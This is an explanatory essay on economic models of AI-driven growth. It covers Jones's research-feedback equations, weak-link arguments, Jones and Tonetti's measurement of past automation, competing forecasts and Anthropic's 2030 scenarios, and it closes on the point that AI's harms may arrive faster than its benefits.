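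In Jones's formula with a β of 3, automating 5 percent of research would do almost nothing. The results differ so much partly because a single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. β is about 0.2 for computer chips, and a field that improves so easily can speed up progress in others. The network is therefore an improvement on the single equation. But the six-year figure depends on recent AI trends continuing and on how much software progress helps other research, and there is much less evidence on the second than on β.

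Forethought, a research group where Davidson works, has also estimated the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating once machines do the research. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts it at about 50 percent if only software improves, 65 percent if only chip technology improves and 80 percent if only chip production expands. These figures are subjective judgements about AI progress, which could accelerate for some time without much effect on income.

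A literal singularity looks less likely than these models suggest. Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a singularity requires each round of feedback to get shorter, with its length shrinking rapidly towards zero. Jones's equations include no delay for each round, but building a chip factory or training a new model takes time. Growth could still be very fast. Ord points out that it can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, as in Jones's model when α equals β. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years only slightly reduce the growth rate they predict.

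### One family of models

Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, argues that this debate relies too heavily on what he calls "the Jones model". In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, he contrasted it with Schumpeterian models, in which a firm innovates only if it can expect to profit before a competitor overtakes it. If new products arrive too quickly, firms can't recover the cost of developing them, so growth has to stay slow enough for innovation to be profitable. Taken literally, many of these models also imply that automating research would change nothing, because they already treat research as spending on equipment. Trammell thinks this goes too far and that Jones's account is closer to the truth, but he sees signs of the cost-recovery problem in the AI industry, where companies spend heavily on AI models that competitors soon surpass.

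Trammell also criticizes the exponent λ. In Jones's equation, enough extra researchers can make progress as fast as one likes, even if each extra researcher adds less than the last. But no number of engineers could redesign an assembly line in five minutes. If research has a speed limit of this kind, the model exaggerates what a sudden large increase in AI researchers could achieve. But part of the limit comes from people's difficulty in sharing what they know. AI systems might divide up work more easily or combine into larger minds, in which case a λ estimated from human teams would be too low and the model could understate their progress. Trammell considers the model useful close to the conditions we have observed, but full automation would be a long way from them.

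### AI research in 2026

In 2021, Jones described machines replacing people in every task as "quite far-fetched". That is harder to say now. Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. AI has also contributed to the theory of explosive growth. After Trammell found an error in a proof by Aghion and colleagues, Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which produced a proof so neat that he wished he had thought of it himself. But neither development gives a value for α, which covers all the research that raises productivity, including clinical trials, field tests and prototypes. The proof shows only that a machine can do one difficult task. AI companies work in just one field, and their growing use of AI doesn't show how much of their research still depends on people. Economy-wide growth is harder still to infer, because a new idea adds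 to income only when people put it to use.

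## Why tasks left to people could slow an acceleration

In his lecture slides, Jones (2025) describes AI as the latest form of automation, which has gone on for more than two centuries. Aghion and colleagues explain the steady growth of that period by arguing that the tasks in an economy are complements, so plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. When machines make a task cheap, people buy more of its output, but not enough to maintain its share of their spending. Spending shifts toward tasks that are still hard to improve, and the part of the economy that improves fastest becomes a smaller share of the whole.

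Computers show how tasks left to people can limit the gains from automation. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business income going to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. But the figures date from 2024, before most of the boom in data centres.

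### What an infinitely productive task is worth

Suppose a product requires an easy task and a hard one, and output is 1/(1/E + 1/H), where E and H are the amounts of each. If both are 2, output is 1. If a machine then makes E infinite, output doubles to 2 and stays there until somebody increases H. The hard task is what Jones calls a weak link.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is 1/2 in this example. Below one, every task is essential. In the general model, output raised to the power (ε − 1)/ε is a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals the task's share of total costs. When ε is below one the power is negative, so the term for an infinitely productive task shrinks to zero. If such tasks made up a share s of costs, a fraction 1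 − s of the sum remains, and undoing the power gives

output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

The table applies the formula to three cases: software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP; all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third; and 95 percent of everything.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
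| Cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95 percent) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited software would make the country about 2 percent richer if ε is 0.5. Unlimited cognitive work would make it 19 percent richer if ε is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They take this value from a survey of studies on how easily capital replaces labour, but estimates in other recent studies they cite are between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat all these values as upper limits, because the estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. The choice of ε matters a great deal once the automated share is large.

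The formula also holds everything else fixed, including where people work. If the cognitive workers all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at ε = 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent (assuming that other labour and capital each account for a third of costs). Retraining them would take years, but over a few decades 19 percent is too low, even if the model's other assumptions are accepted.

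### Measuring past automation

Before simulating the future, Jones and Christopher Tonetti, a fellow economist at Stanford, wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation. They circulated several drafts during 2026, and the National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper on 23 November as *Past Automation and Future AI*. In the February abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced, they wrote that machines had improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. They lowered that minimum to 3 points in the draft of 29 March, where they also warned that "the numbers may change".

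In their model, firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. A firm switches at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines the rate at which people get better at their tasks with everything else that raises productivity. In the March draft, TFP in American private business grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, the capital share was 35 percent and the baseline was −0.1 percent. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

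Better machines alone would not have kept growth going. As machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper, and capital's share of income falls unless machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had improved as they did, at least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. For computers, cars, retail and software, where they assume automation stopped in 1987, the loss ranges from 20 to 57 percent. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave at Princeton in February, had put automation's contribution to growth at around half.

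No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The method is cheap and other people can repeat it, but the March draft gives no margin of error, and its printed instructions for the car industry refer, apparently by mistake, to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task.

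The results depend heavily on the estimated automation rate. When machines take over some tasks, workers concentrate on fewer, and each remaining task gets more labour. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti subtract this effect, which is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points a year, from the 2.3 percent annual growth in what labour contributes. This leaves almost nothing, so the accounting attributes growth to machines. If the true automation rate was half as high, the baseline rises to 1.1 percent and explains nearly all of TFP growth. The minimum gap between machines and people then drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The real gap could still be larger, but the accounting would no longer show it. In the computer industry, the gap is still 2 points when the automation rate is halved.

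### The feedback in the model

The forward-looking half of the paper keeps the review's β of 3, but research now uses a fixed share of the economy's output instead of a number of researchers. Anything that makes output cheaper therefore makes research cheaper too, and the same process automates both. New ideas make machines better at every task, and people slightly better. As machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, output rises and the research budget rises with it, funding more ideas.

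Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes, as with full automation in the previous section. If people must always do some of the work, growth ends up at the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that such work might include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. They simulate this case by assuming that machines never take over 3 percent of tasks.

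In their baseline case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. Whether growth explodes then depends on a number they call Φ (phi):

Φ = (p + m·k/(1 − k))/β

Here p and m are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and k is the share of income that capital settles at. The factor k/(1 − k) is there because machines help to produce more machines. If the whole economy's output rises by 1 percent, the extra research eventually raises income per person by Φ percent, which raises output again. With Φ below one, each round of this feedback is smaller than the last, and growth settles at

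long-run growth of income per person = Φn/(1 − Φ)

With Φ above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes, even if the population is constant. The simpler formula n/(β − α) has the same kind of threshold.

For private business as a whole, p is 0.5, m is 4.13 and k is about 0.36, so Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, long-run growth would be stable at 19 percent a year, far higher than anything in history. If the population stopped growing, this growth would eventually fade to zero.

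A Φ of 0.95 is too close to one for us to know whether growth explodes. If capital's share settled at 38 percent of income instead of 36, Φ would pass one, and at 42 percent, the actual share in 2023, it would be about 1.16. This makes little difference for a long time because the economy approaches either outcome slowly. In the March simulation, the results look the same for about 75 years whether people always keep some tasks or machines take them all.

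In slides from a talk on 1 May 2026, Jones updates the results in the March draft. If automation continues as in the past, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 3 percent late in this century, and people are then 38 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the other case, which the slides call "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, and growth reaches 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040. The March draft had 6.1 and 9.6 percent for the same years.

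In the March version of this fast case, Φ is 2.06 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the work. Jones and Tonetti call this slow, since a single equation with the same Φ and starting growth would reach infinite income after 23 years. The full model takes about 40 because human tasks slow growth. But the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent, and nothing like that has shown up in American productivity. The 13 percent is better understood as a forecast for twenty years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, whenever that happens.

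### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past growth but sees nothing in it specific to AI. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, although companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. It doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Its parameters are fitted to decades of data from before machines could act as workers, so progress since about 2021 hardly affects them.

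The strongest of these objections is the one about the data. If one technology can learn most kinds of cognitive work, machines might take over in ten years what would have taken fifty at the old rate, and no analysis of the years since 1950 could rule that out. Two other objections are weaker. Companies have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks, and the historical automation rate already includes whatever success they had. Adding digital workers as a separate input, as Coey suggests, would also change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. The model would treat a software agent that does an accountant's job as a machine that has become very good at accounting.

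In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. That is more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest case, because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. They disagree mostly about the speed of automation, which is the number Jones and Tonetti measure least well.

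The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They point out that 4.7 percent a year would already double income in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would multiply it by ten in 15 years and by a hundred in 30. They have also bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

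They argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology advance explosively.

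The second condition is the weak-links argument from the buyer's side. The fifth may not be necessary, since they say a textbook growth model can explode just because capital replaces labour. The first probably matters most. Their cautious baseline is also well above the 3 percent that Jones and Tonetti get from past patterns. Few people in this debate seem to think that AI will just continue the old trend.

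### Scenarios for 2030 and the evidence so far

Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, has published its own scenarios, which Jones helped write. The company approached him when his essay was in proof at the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to the author's note in a Chinese version of the article by 冷眸 (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* adds that he works at the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, and co-leads a group advising the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. AI companies employ people on both sides of the argument, as Imas has joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

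Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios for the United States. In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32.4 percent higher in the extreme one. Growth is about twice the normal rate in the substantial scenario and reaches 15 percent a year in the extreme one. The technical report, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In a survey of 10,980 American adults, the median answers about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

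The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent about ten years before the fast case in Jones's slides reaches 13, even though it also treats tasks as complements, with ε at 0.5. Automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical work such as experiments still holds research up. Nearly all the growth comes from AI taking over existing cognitive work within a few years, the kind of one-off gain that Erdil and Besiroglu described. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a singularity. They consider its estimate of the effect on innovation a likely minimum.

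*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, by the American research organisation RAND, simulates economic growth with AI agents working on their own and with AI that remains a tool. Annual GDP growth is an average of 3.8 percentage points higher with the agents. The median difference is 2.6 points, because a few simulations with enormous growth pull up the average.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work done by June 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but the improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Yet the paper also finds that AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cites as one example the recent "apparent resolution"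 of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Weak links would produce such a contrast, but so would the first years of a rapid transformation, before firms had reorganised around the new machines. Factories took decades to make full use of electric motors. Carollo and colleagues themselves expect large and lasting productivity effects. Low productivity growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against forecasts that AI would already have transformed the economy, but only weak evidence about what will happen by 2040.

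### Slow benefits, fast harms

In his essay in the journal's summer 2026 issue, Jones places the likely future between a dramatic acceleration and business as usual. Growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but this may take decades. The title of a 2026 Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, emphasizes the delay. Jones puts more weight on how large the eventual change could be. In his May slides, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he says that a change can still be very large if it takes 30 years instead of 5.

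He also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Machines have to improve almost every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but an attacker only has to break one. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although the rest of the craft worked. Jones gives the example of a criminal who uses a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

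The argument is most convincing for attacks that take place entirely on computers. Making and spreading a biological weapon involves a series of tasks, many of them physical, and a shortage of laboratory skill could slow an attacker just as it slows a drug company. Even so, an attacker can choose the easiest of all the points that defenders have to protect, so Jones has good reason to expect some harms well before most of the gains. He suggests in the slides that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, a third of 1 percent of its GDP.
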